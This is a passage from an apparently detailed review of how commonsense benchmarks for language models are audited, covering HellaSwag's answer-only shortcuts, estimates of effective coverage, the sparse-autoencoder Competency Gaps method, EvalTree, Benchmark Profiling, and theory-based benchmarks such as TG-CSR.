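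Models' part-whole knowledge also looks weak compared with their knowledge of other relations. Cao, Yamada and colleagues report earlier work that tested Pythia-12b, an open model from 2023, and scored its answers from 0 to 1 for closeness to the right word. It scored 0.12 when naming the whole to which a thing belongs and 0.51 when naming the thing's category. In their own experiments, people did significantly better than six models on all six relations tested, including part-whole in both directions.

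Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka ran the only test here with models from 2026, asking them to name the relation between two dictionary definitions. The test includes 659 part-whole pairs, and the models often failed to recognise the relation in either order. Replacing "meronym" with "is a part of" made no significant difference in preliminary trials, so unfamiliar terms don't seem to be the cause.

These failures may understate what current models know about parts. The models had to answer without reasoning, and they saw only definitions, so they could not use the fact that "wheel" and "car" often occur together. Leaving out the words also removes some ambiguity, since night is the opposite of day in one sense of "day" and part of it in the other. Still, the result suggests that listing an object's parts, which GPT-4 did very well, is easier than recognising a part from its description.

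None of these tests checks whether a model knows when a part of a part is also part of the whole. A simple test could pair similar-looking chains, such as feather, wing and bird with branch, tree and forest, and ask whether the first thing is part of the last. A model that treats "part of" as always transitive would wrongly say that a branch is part of a forest, and one that never combines facts would miss that a feather is part of a bird. People would have to write most of the chains by hand and leave out cases on which linguists disagree, such as whether a finger is part of an arm.

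## HellaSwag: when a question does not test what its label says

Labels on CommonsenseQA questions understate the need for part-whole knowledge, but the label on HellaSwag, a widely used benchmark from 2019, overstates what its questions require. Every question is meant to test knowledge of what is likely to happen next in some situation, yet a language model can answer more than half of them correctly without being given the situation.

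Each question describes a situation and offers four endings. In one, a man is sitting on a roof, and the endings have him wrapping a pair of skis, ripping off "level tiles", holding a Rubik's cube or pulling up roofing. The last is correct. About a third of the questions come from video captions and the rest from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The correct ending is the real next caption or passage, and a language model wrote the other three. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, list the benchmark's knowledge types as temporal and physical. (The list of thirteen types has no single entry for physical knowledge, which falls mostly under quality, utility and spatial.)

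### How the wrong endings came about

HellaSwag replaced SWAG, an earlier benchmark in the same format on which BERT had nearly matched people. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) report that BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG and still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, compared with 25% for guessing. BERT evidently did so well because it could learn to recognise the style of the machine-written endings.

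The new benchmark uses a better text generator and adversarial filtering. In this procedure, a program trains a model to tell real endings from generated ones, replaces the generated endings that the model spots easily, and repeats this many times. Crowd workers then identified generated endings that seemed realistic, and the researchers replaced those too. People scored 95.6% on the finished benchmark, and BERT-large scored 47.3%.

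This procedure kept endings that fooled BERT and looked wrong to people. It did not favour endings that make sense by themselves and are wrong only in the situation described, which are the distractors that force a reader to use the situation. The difficulty therefore depended on BERT being poor at recognising nonsense. Zellers and colleagues foresaw that later models might find the answers through spurious patterns, and recommended building a new benchmark when that happened.

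### The answer-only baseline

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how much of a model's score could come from the answer options alone. They used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, and scored each option by the average log probability of its tokens. In the answer-only baseline, Gopher did not see the question. Both scores in the table are zero-shot.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only | Question and options | Share of the above-chance score that options alone achieve |
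|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 59% |
| PhysicalIQA | 50.0% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 76% |
| SocialIQA | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 18% |
| WinoGrande | 50.0% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 4% |

Gopher is long out of date, but researchers still use the same questions. On PhysicalIQA, including the question raised the score by only 7.3 points. On HellaSwag, the score from the answers alone also rose with model size, from 25.8% for the smallest of six models to 57.0% for Gopher, so some of the apparent progress in common sense came from models getting better at picking the ending that looked most likely.

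A model's low answer-only score doesn't prove that the options are free of cues. After training on SocialIQA, BERT-large scored nine points higher than Gopher when both saw only that benchmark's answer options.

### The faults that an audit found

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) examined all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, the public questions most researchers test on. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each question, along with the ending marked correct, and had it check the question against a list of faults.

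| Fault | All questions | From video captions | From WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one wrong ending is garbled or nonsensical | 85.1% | 67.8% | 93.3% |
| language errors in a wrong ending | 68.6% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| language errors in the prompt | 30.9% | 46.1% | 23.6% |
| language errors in the correct ending | 24.1% | 17.3% | 27.3% |
| more than one correct ending | 8.0% | 11.7% | 6.2% |
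| ethical concerns | 4.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| incoherent prompt | 4.0% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| correct ending doesn't follow logically | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| another ending is better than the official one | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

One garbled ending recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Anyone can reject it without knowing what the article was about.

The largest figure, 85.1% for nonsensical endings, is the least certain. Two people checked 100 of the questions and agreed on whether a wrong ending was nonsensical only 40% of the time, less often than expected by chance. Gemini agreed with one of them on 79% of the questions and with the other on 47%. The figures for language errors are more reliable, since the two people agreed 73% to 86% of the time and Gemini did about as well. A question with one nonsensical ending still has three others to choose from, so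 the 85.1% doesn't mean that 85.1% of the questions are trivial.

The faults shift scores in both directions, for reasons unrelated to common sense. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, answered 62% of all the questions correctly, 65% of those with language errors in a wrong ending, and 52% of those with language errors in the correct one.

### Removing the prompt

Chizhov and colleagues then tested ten openly available models with the prompt removed, and again with the prompt replaced by "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text. Eight models had one to two billion parameters, and the other two, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2, had 32 billion. Each model's answer was the ending to which it assigned the highest average log probability. The researchers also showed the two larger models all four endings together and had them reply with a number.

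On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same without the prompt, compared with the roughly 25% expected if the endings gave no information and the models guessed. The abstract also gives 68% for the filler text, but the published results for that test average 65%. The table shows some of the results as shares of all questions.

| Model and method | Same answer without the prompt | Right both times | Same wrong answer both times | Right only with the prompt |
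|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, probability | 69% | 43% | 26% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, probability | 65% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, probability | 71% | 60% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reply | 70% | 67% | 3% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 32B, probability | 74% | 64% | 9% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 32B, reply | 50% | 45% | 5% | 41% |

The 68% is a poor measure of how many questions can be answered without their prompts, because it includes wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 repeated a wrong answer on 39% of the questions, which may only mean that it couldn't use the prompt. The result also depends on the method, since OLMo 2 kept 74% of its answers with one method and 50% with the other.

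A stronger result is that all ten models answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without the prompt. If their successes had been independent of one another, their individual scores imply that this would have happened on about 0.04% of the questions. The models must have been responding to the same features of the endings. (The figure of 75% for questions that at least one model got right is much less impressive. Ten models guessing independently would reach 94%.)

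### The BenCheck package

Chizhov and colleagues collected their tests in BenCheck, a software package for auditing other multiple-choice benchmarks. It has five checks:

- **Answer length** compares the lengths of the options and counts how often the correct one is longest or shortest. Scoring by average probability favours longer options, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% on HellaSwag when the correct ending was the longest and 59% otherwise.
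- **Position** counts how often the correct answer comes first, second and so on, and whether the model prefers certain positions.
- **Prompt importance** repeats the two experiments above.
- **Placeholder answer** replaces the correct option with "none of the above". If a model that had been wrong now chooses the placeholder, the original official answer may have been faulty.
- **Language** uses a model to find errors in the question and the options.

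The placeholder check is the hardest to interpret. On HellaSwag, the model switched to "none of the above" in 32% of the cases where it had been wrong. This could mean that the official answers were faulty or that the model was unsure of every option.

They ran the package on four benchmarks with Gemma 3 12B. Global PIQA is a newer, hand-corrected, multilingual version of PhysicalIQA, and the table includes only its English questions.

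| Benchmark | Guessing | With the prompt | No prompt | Filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 52.3% |
| PhysicalIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| Global PIQA | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% | 70.0% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

Global PIQA has far fewer language errors than the original, but Gemma loses even less of its score when the prompt is missing. Correcting the language evidently doesn't make the prompt necessary. WinoGrande's options are single words taken from the sentence, usually two names or two objects, so without the sentence a model has no basis for choosing between them.

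### From nominal to effective coverage

Nominal coverage is the share of questions labeled with a knowledge type, and effective coverage is the share a model cannot answer without that knowledge. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, give a rule for estimating effective coverage. If a model answers a question correctly, and still does so after the part that calls for a given skill is removed, the question does not require that skill.

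If even one model can answer a question without the skill, the question does not require it. A model's failure is only weak evidence that the skill is needed, because another model might succeed. Questions that the model got wrong in the first place give no information.

In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions, and 600 of them are labeled "temporal", so the nominal coverage is 60%. A model answers 500 of the 600 correctly. When researchers remove the description of what happened first, it still answers 380 of those 500 correctly.

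Some of the 380 will be lucky guesses. If x questions can be answered without the description and the model guesses on the rest, then

380 = x + (500 − x)/4,

which gives x = 340. The other 160 need the description, and the 100 questions that the model never got right could go either way. Effective coverage is therefore between 16% and 26%.

Even this figure is too high, because the description also gives the topic. The roof question needs its prompt, but a model that merely associates "roof" with "roofing" will get it right. Suppose the researchers supply only the topic, such as "a man on a roof", and find that the model can still answer 60 of the 160 questions. The lower limit then falls to 10%.

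Qwen 2.5 answered 92% of HellaSwag's questions correctly with the prompt, and 67% correctly both with and without it. By the same calculation as before, about 59% of the questions can be answered without the prompt, 33% need it, and 8% are undecided. At most 41% would therefore test the reasoning they are labeled as testing. OLMo 2's replies give a range of 55% to 69%, but Qwen's range of 33% to 41% is the better estimate, because a question is disqualified if even one model can answer it without the prompt. These figures are rough, since they assume that a model without usable information guesses evenly among the four endings.

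The formula for the gain from training on one knowledge type should also use effective coverage as c. On the invented benchmark, a small gain from temporal training would suggest a model gap if coverage were really 60%. At an effective coverage of 16% to 26%, an evaluation gap becomes much more likely.

### When an unchanged answer is common sense

A good objection is that a model may choose the same ending without the prompt because only that ending describes a sensible event, and recognising a sensible event is itself common sense. In one HellaSwag question, a wrong ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. A reader can reject it without the context, but must know how traffic lights work. Chizhov and colleagues partly agree, conceding that the benchmark gives some useful signal about models, though one that mixes several abilities.

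The objection is a better defense of the physical half of HellaSwag's label than of the temporal half. Rejecting an impossible or absurd event can take physical knowledge, so a question may still test that without its prompt. Temporal knowledge is about what follows what, and a model that sees only the endings doesn't know what came before. It can use temporal knowledge only to judge the order of events within an ending, unless it works out the missing situation for itself.

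Models can sometimes infer a missing question from its answer options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) had models guess the question from the options and then answer their own guess. On HellaSwag, three of the four models did better this way than when they simply chose an ending. The paper also examined 43 of LLaMA-2's guesses on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, that were answerable and led to the correct option. Of these, 42% matched the original question in meaning. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found a higher rate on ARC among models that write out their reasoning. When such a model tried to infer the question and chose correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Nobody has published such a comparison for HellaSwag,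 whose prompts are harder to guess because they run to several sentences.

Memorization could also explain some unchanged answers, because the correct endings are real text and many come from public WikiHow articles. Chizhov and colleagues doubt this, since models repeated their wrong answers too. They also found that models kept their answers no more often on questions that closely resembled one in HellaSwag's training set. This comparison would not detect a model that had seen the validation questions or the WikiHow articles.

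An audit can separate some of these cases. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as having a shortcut only if strong models answer it from the options alone and guess the question wrongly. This excludes questions whose options reveal the question. It would still flag the red-light question if the models rejected the bad advice without guessing the situation, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

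A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is given. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, showed this for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They edited the context so that the correct label changed, and the models often changed their answers to match. A wider study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that whether models do this depends on the task and the data.

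In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a commonsense test that models cannot solve from the options alone. They searched six benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, PhysicalIQA and SocialIQA, for pairs of questions in which each one's answer was a plausible distractor for the other. They then gave both questions in a pair the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different one correct each time. A model that ignores the question gets at most one of the two right. Twelve models ranked almost the same on these 820 questions as on the original benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, so no model ranked where it did mainly because it was unusually good at guessing from the options.

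That is reassuring for anyone using such benchmarks to rank models. It matters less for coverage, which depends on what a question requires rather than how a particular model answers it. But the same pairing would help with coverage too. If HellaSwag offered the same endings after two different situations, each ending would have to make sense in one of them, and a model could no longer succeed by finding the only sensible sentence.

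## Competency Gaps: finding untested concepts from a model's own activations

Source labels, skill labels and tests without the prompt all start from a list of knowledge types that people wrote. A type missing from the list is easy to overlook, as location was in CommonsenseQA 2.0. Competency Gaps, a method that Bohacek and colleagues published in December 2025 and extended in June 2026, takes its list from a language model's activations. It gives each item two scores, one for how much a benchmark's questions involve it and one for how well the model answers those questions. The 2021 experiment used a single number, the gain, for both.

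### Concepts inside a model

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long row of numbers called activations. A single number is seldom meaningful because the model uses it to help represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a much simpler model that helps separate these things. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each row of activations by adding a few of them together. It is called sparse because a training penalty keeps nearly all the patterns at zero for any one token. This sparsity pushes each pattern towards a single recognisable subject.

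Bohacek and colleagues call these patterns concepts. Google DeepMind, on the web page for *Gemma Scope*, its set of autoencoders for the Gemma models, compares each one to a detector that lights up for a particular concept. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance. Once the dictionary exists, another language model reads the passages where a concept was most active and writes a short label for it, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

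The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,500 concepts, and the one for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,400. Using a dictionary typically adds only a few percent to the computing that an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process the questions, and it requires no training on any knowledge type.

### The two scores

For every question, the method adds up a concept's activation over all the tokens and divides by the number of tokens, so that long questions don't count for more than short ones. Call the result a. Adding up a over all the questions in a benchmark gives the concept's total, T. The first score compares that total with the average concept:

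activation coverage = T / (average T over all concepts).

Bohacek and colleagues call this simply coverage, but it is not the share of questions that need a knowledge type. A score of 2 means that the concept was twice as active as the average concept. The second score is the model's accuracy, with more weight on the questions where the concept was more active:

performance = Σ (m × a) / T, summed over the questions.

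Here m is 1 if the model answered the question correctly and 0 otherwise. An invented benchmark with three questions and three concepts shows how the scores work.

| | Model's answer | "kitchens" | "anger" | "parts of a whole" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 2 | wrong | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Question 3 | right | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Activation coverage | | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
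| Performance | | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |

The average total is 3, so the coverages are 6/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Coverages always average 1, so each is relative to the others. Adding ten more questions about kitchens would lower the coverage of "parts of a whole", even though the benchmark would have just as many questions about parts as before.

The performance of 0 for "parts of a whole" comes from one wrong answer. Question 2 may have been hard for a reason unrelated to parts, such as a confusing sentence, but the wrong answer counts against every concept active on it. A concept that mostly occurs in hard questions will therefore look like a weakness of the model.

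For a suite of benchmarks, the method averages each concept's scores across benchmarks, so small benchmarks count as much as large ones. The paper describes the coverage score as an average over only the benchmarks in which the concept is active, but its formula divides by the total number of benchmarks. A concept active in only one of ten benchmarks, with a coverage of 2 there, would score 2 by the description and 0.2 by the formula. A concept is "missing" if its coverage is below a very small threshold. Of the rest, the bottom tenth are "underrepresented" and the top tenth "overrepresented", so even a well-balanced suite would have thousands of underrepresented concepts.

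A model gap is a concept whose performance falls below the same tiny threshold, so the model got practically every question involving it wrong. This can easily happen to rare concepts by chance. If a concept is active on only three questions and the model typically answers half of such questions correctly, it has a one in eight chance of missing all three.

### What the method found

The revised paper covers five open models of two to eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason. The ten main benchmarks test factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. They include SocialIQA and WinoGrande, but not CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag or PhysicalIQA.

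Most concepts had little activation coverage, and a few had so much that they dominated any average. This is a right skew, though the paper calls it a left skew in one place and a right skew in another. The most active concepts for Llama included one for English Premier League football and one that marks the start of a new conversation or topic. The second probably reflects the format of the questions, since each one starts a new topic.

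The whole benchmark suite missed 314 concepts in the Llama dictionary, or about 1% by the researchers' count. Many of them concern how an assistant talks about itself, such as explaining why it needs more information, and others are legal concepts. Each benchmark on its own missed at least 30% of the dictionary's concepts, except Vectara, which tests whether summaries are accurate.

That 30% sounds worse than it is, because a benchmark doesn't need to test every concept. PAIR, a research group at Google, mapped the Gemma Scope dictionary and found that many of its concepts concern programming, probably because the training text contained a lot of code. A benchmark about social situations should miss those. Bohacek and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each labelled concept could plausibly affect accuracy on each benchmark. It rated 20.9% of the 45,199 labelled Llama concepts relevant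 to SocialIQA and 4.9% relevant to WinoGrande. By those ratings, SocialIQA could miss 79% of the labelled concepts without missing any relevant ones.

The missing concepts that seem relevant are more informative. To find them, the researchers gave Gemini a description of the benchmark and the list of missing concepts, and asked it which were critical. They also checked examples in their web tool. The table shows their published examples for SocialIQA, which differ between dictionaries.

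| Dictionary | Concepts missing from SocialIQA |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | a speaker defending planned actions against expectations; instructions about how someone should behave |
| Gemma 2 2B | social dynamics and collaborative efforts; socio-cultural analysis and individualised experiences |
| DeepSeek's Llama | code comments and fragments; the word "root" and legal terms |

The Llama examples are plausible gaps. SocialIQA describes people in the third person, so nobody in it defends a plan in their own words, which a test of social understanding might well include. The DeepSeek examples are irrelevant to social understanding. The Gemma examples are the strangest, because almost every SocialIQA scene involves social dynamics. Perhaps the concept responds to writing about social dynamics, as in a sociology article, and not to scenes that show them, such as Alex dropping the dinner. If so,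 the concept is narrower than its label.

The missing concepts for DeepSeek's model include one labeled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although the suite contains MATH, a set of competition problems that includes trigonometry. Either the label is too broad, or other concepts were active on those problems instead.

The method's most convincing findings are missing topics. In MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, the researchers looked for pairs of concepts that were almost never active together. One pair, Cuba with invasions or military conflict, suggested that the Cuban Missile Crisis was missing, and another suggested that the Arab Spring was. A keyword search and a manual review found no questions on either. In SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark built from twelve software projects, compilation and computer security had low coverage, and none of the twelve projects is a compiler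 or a security tool. These checks are useful because anyone can repeat them without an autoencoder.

The researchers also checked one model gap directly. Qwen3-4B had a low performance score on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names". They wrote a logic problem about two unnamed people and ran it ten times, then ten more times with the people named Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right 80% of the time without the names and 30% with them. This result is suggestive, but a gap at least that large between two sets of ten runs would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Any names might make the problem harder, so a version with the names Tom and David is also needed.

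### How stable the scores are

To test stability, Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times and randomly dropped 20% of each benchmark's questions each time. For Llama, the standard deviation was 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for activation coverage. For Gemma, the figures were 0.012 and 0.011.

These figures understate the uncertainty, because the reruns shared most of their questions. For an ordinary average, reruns that each drop a random 20% of the questions have a standard deviation half the usual sampling error (√(0.2/0.8) = 0.5). The scores are weighted averages and ratios, so this rule holds only roughly, but it suggests doubling the figures. A coverage error of 0.05 hardly matters for a concept that scores 2, but it would matter a great deal for the low-scoring concepts that decide whether there is a gap. In one of the paper's comparisons, seven groups of concepts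 had average coverage between 0.01 and 0.04 in SocialIQA. Rare concepts probably vary less than common ones, but a single standard deviation for the whole dictionary can't show how much less.

A second check removed the 100 questions most strongly linked to the concepts on which the model did best, and Llama's median performance score fell by 0.6%. Removing the questions most strongly linked to its worst concepts raised the score by 1.3%. Both changes are expected, since removing questions that a model mostly gets right should lower its average whether or not the concepts are meaningful.

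The researchers also scored Llama's answers using Gemma's activations and dictionary. The distributions had similar shapes and medians, and some concepts at the extremes seemed to correspond. For example, Llama scored low on explaining time requirements with its own dictionary, and on dates and numeric sequences with Gemma's. But a few similar pairs are easy to find among tens of thousands of labels. The researchers acknowledge earlier evidence that retraining an autoencoder can produce different concepts.

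However, borrowing a dictionary could in principle let someone score the answers of a model whose activations are secret, by running the questions through an open model. The concepts would then describe how the open model represents the questions, and would give no information about the secret model's internals.

### Would part-whole reasoning appear as one concept?

The knowledge types in commonsense research are relations between things, while many labelled concepts are topics, phrases or features of a conversation. None of the example concepts that Bohacek and colleagues publish is clearly a spatial or part-whole relation, but the dictionaries do contain such concepts. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the dictionaries, covers Gemma 2 2B at the same layer and dictionary size as the paper. It labels one concept "phrases indicating divisions or components of a whole" and another "prepositions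 and spatial relationships".

Both labels describe wording. At an earlier layer of the same model, one concept has three automatic labels on Neuronpedia. The longest mentions parts of a whole and components of a structure, and the shortest is "part of". A detector for the words "part of" would be active on a question about which part of the day is coolest, and probably silent on one about where in a car a driver keeps a map, even though only answering the second requires knowing what a car contains.

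The choice of layer matters too. At layer 9, Neuronpedia has a concept for "spatial relationships and locations of objects", which is closer to knowledge of typical location than the prepositions at layer 20 are. For one concept in the larger Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia shows labels from two models, one mentioning proximity and the other direction. A researcher searching the labels for "direction" would miss this concept if only the first model had labelled it.

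Distinctness may be even harder to find. Stanford NLP's *Concept* page for contrast covers conjunctions and transitional phrases, such as "nonetheless", that link contrasting statements. These have little to do with knowing that food safety is different from food security.

A knowledge type may also be spread over many concepts. Bohacek and colleagues mention a known fault called feature absorption, in which a specific concept activates in place of a more general one that should also apply. Suppose the dictionary has one concept for parts of a whole and another for car parts. A question about gearshifts may activate only the car-parts concept. The general concept would then have low coverage even in a benchmark full of part-whole questions.

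Labelled questions could show how much these problems matter. If the part-whole concept were no more active on the 23 CommonsenseQA questions that Talmor and colleagues labelled "has parts" than on the other 77 in their sample, its activation coverage would be no evidence of whether the benchmark tests part-whole knowledge. SocialIQA allows a larger test, because its templates fix the relation behind each question. Researchers could delete every question about what someone needed to do beforehand and see which concepts lose coverage. If none did, the method could not detect a missing relation in that benchmark.

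Even with a good part-whole concept, the method would have two limitations, which the researchers acknowledge. It cannot detect a concept that is missing from the model's dictionary, so a type of knowledge that a model lacks entirely may not appear as either kind of gap. Activation also does not establish ability, because a model can represent a subject and still be unable to use it. The method therefore needs a separate performance score, but that score is undefined when no question activates the concept, so an evaluation gap leaves the model's ability unknown.

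### Trees of capabilities

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the benchmark's questions and needs no access to the model's activations. A language model describes the ability that each question requires. A program turns these descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones, then repeatedly splits each group until every question is a leaf of a tree. The language model then names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

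The method then looks for branches of the tree where a model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch as a weakness only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are also below the threshold, and otherwise keeps looking further down. On MATH, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry. Training on synthetic questions aimed at the weaknesses raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on questions written for a generic ability.

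EvalTree is close to skill labelling done by machine, and the size of each branch gives a rough count of coverage. But each question sits in only one place in the tree, even if it needs several skills, so the question about the driver's map would have to go under either location or parts. The tree also contains only what the benchmark contains, so it can show that a branch is small but not that one is missing.

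Zeng and colleagues tested their method by inventing results for a hypothetical model that did badly on chosen abilities and checking whether the method identified those abilities. Competency Gaps would benefit from a similar test on a benchmark with a planted gap.

Bohacek and colleagues also ran EvalTree on their five models, again on MATH. It found 71 weaknesses in Llama, which scored 42.7%, and only 4 in Gemma, which scored 5.3%. Gemma probably scored so low across the benchmark that EvalTree stopped at a few very broad branches. The number of weaknesses therefore does not measure how weak a model is. For DeepSeek's model, EvalTree found weak branches such as polynomial roots, while Competency Gaps found boxed numerical answers and multi-digit numbers. Boxing is a way of formatting an answer, and a low score for boxed answers may only mean that they appear in hard problems.

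### Agreement that was hard to avoid

Bohacek and colleagues also compared their method with AutoDetect (2024), which uses language models to write new questions in 116 categories of mathematics, coding and instruction-following and adapt them to a model's mistakes. AutoDetect found Llama weak in 43 categories. Competency Gaps found 42 of these, which Bohacek and colleagues describe as 98% agreement.

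Competency Gaps also flagged 73 categories that AutoDetect had not, for a total of 115 out of 116. For Gemma, it flagged all 116. A method that flags everything will recover whatever another method finds, so the agreement with AutoDetect is no evidence that Competency Gaps can tell weak categories from strong ones. It flagged so many because Gemini linked each category to several concepts, and a category could count as a gap even when some of its concepts did not. The comparison with garak, a tool that tests models for security faults, has the same problem, because Competency Gaps flagged 9 of 11 categories for Llama and all 11 for Gemma.

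Arena-Hard-Auto, which the researchers used to compare benchmark gaps, has a language model check every question for seven qualities, such as complexity and real-world application. The model labeled every SocialIQA question as specific and 52% as related to real-world applications. These qualities describe a good prompt rather than types of knowledge.

### Disabling one ability at a time

A rival method is more relevant to commonsense research because it was applied to CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) defines ten abilities, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions written by a language model. For each ability, the researchers estimated which of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) mattered most to those questions and set the top 1.024% of weights in one type of layer to zero. They then measured how far the model's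 score on each benchmark fell, as a share of its score above guessing. This is in effect the reverse of the 2021 experiment, which added an ability instead of removing one.

The table shows six of the ten abilities for Llama 3.1 8B. A negative figure means that the score rose.

| Disabled ability | Loss on CommonsenseQA | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| finding rules in patterns | 6.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
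| spatial reasoning | 5.6% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| working with numbers | 4.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| temporal reasoning | 4.1% | 3.1% | −0.2% |
| common sense and causes | 2.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| relations between things | 2.6% | 3.3% | −0.2% |

The spatial training questions are about how objects are arranged on a three-by-three grid, not where people keep butter. So although spatial reasoning has the second-highest figure for CommonsenseQA, that figure may not reflect the benchmark's many location questions. Part-whole knowledge is grouped with office hierarchies and family trees under relations between things, and cannot be separated from them.

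The row for common sense is more doubtful, because it implies that CommonsenseQA depends more on working with numbers than on common sense. Llama scored 77.1% on the benchmark, so disabling work with numbers lowered its accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points and disabling common sense lowered it by about 1.5, or roughly 33 and 18 of the 1,221 development questions. Similarly, on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, disabling factual recall lowered accuracy more than disabling work with numbers. Kim and colleagues treat such results as discoveries about what the benchmarks measure, but they could equally mean that the zeroed weights do not correspond to the abilities.

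Human reviewers matched the written questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time, which supports the questions but doesn't show that the weights were chosen correctly. A useful control would set the same number of randomly chosen weights to zero. If CommonsenseQA scores fell by about as much, the differences between abilities would mostly be due to general damage to the model.

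## Benchmarks designed type by type: TG-CSR and mSCoRe

The methods described so far find gaps in finished benchmarks. Researchers can also try to prevent gaps by deciding beforehand which kinds of everyday knowledge a benchmark should test. TG-CSR (2022) consists of questions written for nine categories of common sense. mSCoRe (2025) labels each reasoning step behind an answer with one of ten skills.

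Both approaches need a list of what to cover. Even with a hundred questions on every item, a benchmark covers common sense only as well as its list does, and that depends on where the list came from.

### Where a list can come from

Ilievski and colleagues took their 13 types from the relations in existing knowledge graphs. This makes each type easy to define, and the graphs supply facts for the questions. But they acknowledge that this approach assumes the relations are enough to express the knowledge that matters. For example, none of the types is a good fit for the knowledge that you would have caught the bus if you had left five minutes earlier.

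A theory of common sense can supply a list of categories that doesn't depend on any database. In a 2017 book, Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs derived such a list by collecting planning strategies from ten domains and writing them in a formal notation. They found 988 concepts common to all ten and grouped them into 48 areas, such as time, space and emotions. This is a more deliberate attempt at completeness than sorting what volunteers typed into ConceptNet, though it could still miss knowledge that people seldom need for planning.

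Researchers can also go through examples and name the skill each one requires, as LoBue and Yates did for the categories that Talmor and colleagues later adapted. Such a list fits the examples well, but it can't include a skill that none of them requires.

The lists also sort different things. Ilievski and colleagues sort facts by the relation they express, TG-CSR sorts questions by the kind of answer, and mSCoRe sorts reasoning steps by the kind of reasoning. The table shows where some pieces of everyday knowledge would probably go on each list.

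| Everyday knowledge | The 13 types | TG-CSR | mSCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| butter is in the refrigerator | spatial | space | no clear place |
| a gearshift is part of a car | part-whole | physical entities | no clear place |
| food safety is not food security | distinctness | no clear place | no clear place |
| how people feel after an accident | temporal | emotions | social |
| how many people fit in a small tent | utility or quality | values and quantities | no clear place |
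| what would have happened otherwise | no clear place | no clear place | counterfactual |
| whether an action is wrong | no clear place | no clear place | moral |

Only the list from the knowledge graphs includes distinctness, so a benchmark could cover all of TG-CSR's categories or all of mSCoRe's skills without any questions about opposites or easily confused things.

### TG-CSR: nine categories from a theory

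Santos, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*, based TG-CSR (Theoretically-Grounded Commonsense Reasoning) on the theory of Gordon and Hobbs. Its categories are nine of the theory's 48 areas: time, space, scheduling, world states, physical entities, activities, goals, emotions, and values and quantities.

They explain that they chose eight of the nine because annotators had agreed well on them in an earlier experiment. *An experimental study measuring human annotator categorization agreement on commonsense sentences* (Santos, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2021) describes that experiment, which supports only part of the choice. Five people rated how relevant eight of the theory's areas were to each of 200 true-or-false sentences from the CycIC benchmark. The researchers took each annotator in turn as the standard and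 measured how well the other four matched. They used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to sentences inside and outside a category, so guessing scores 50%.

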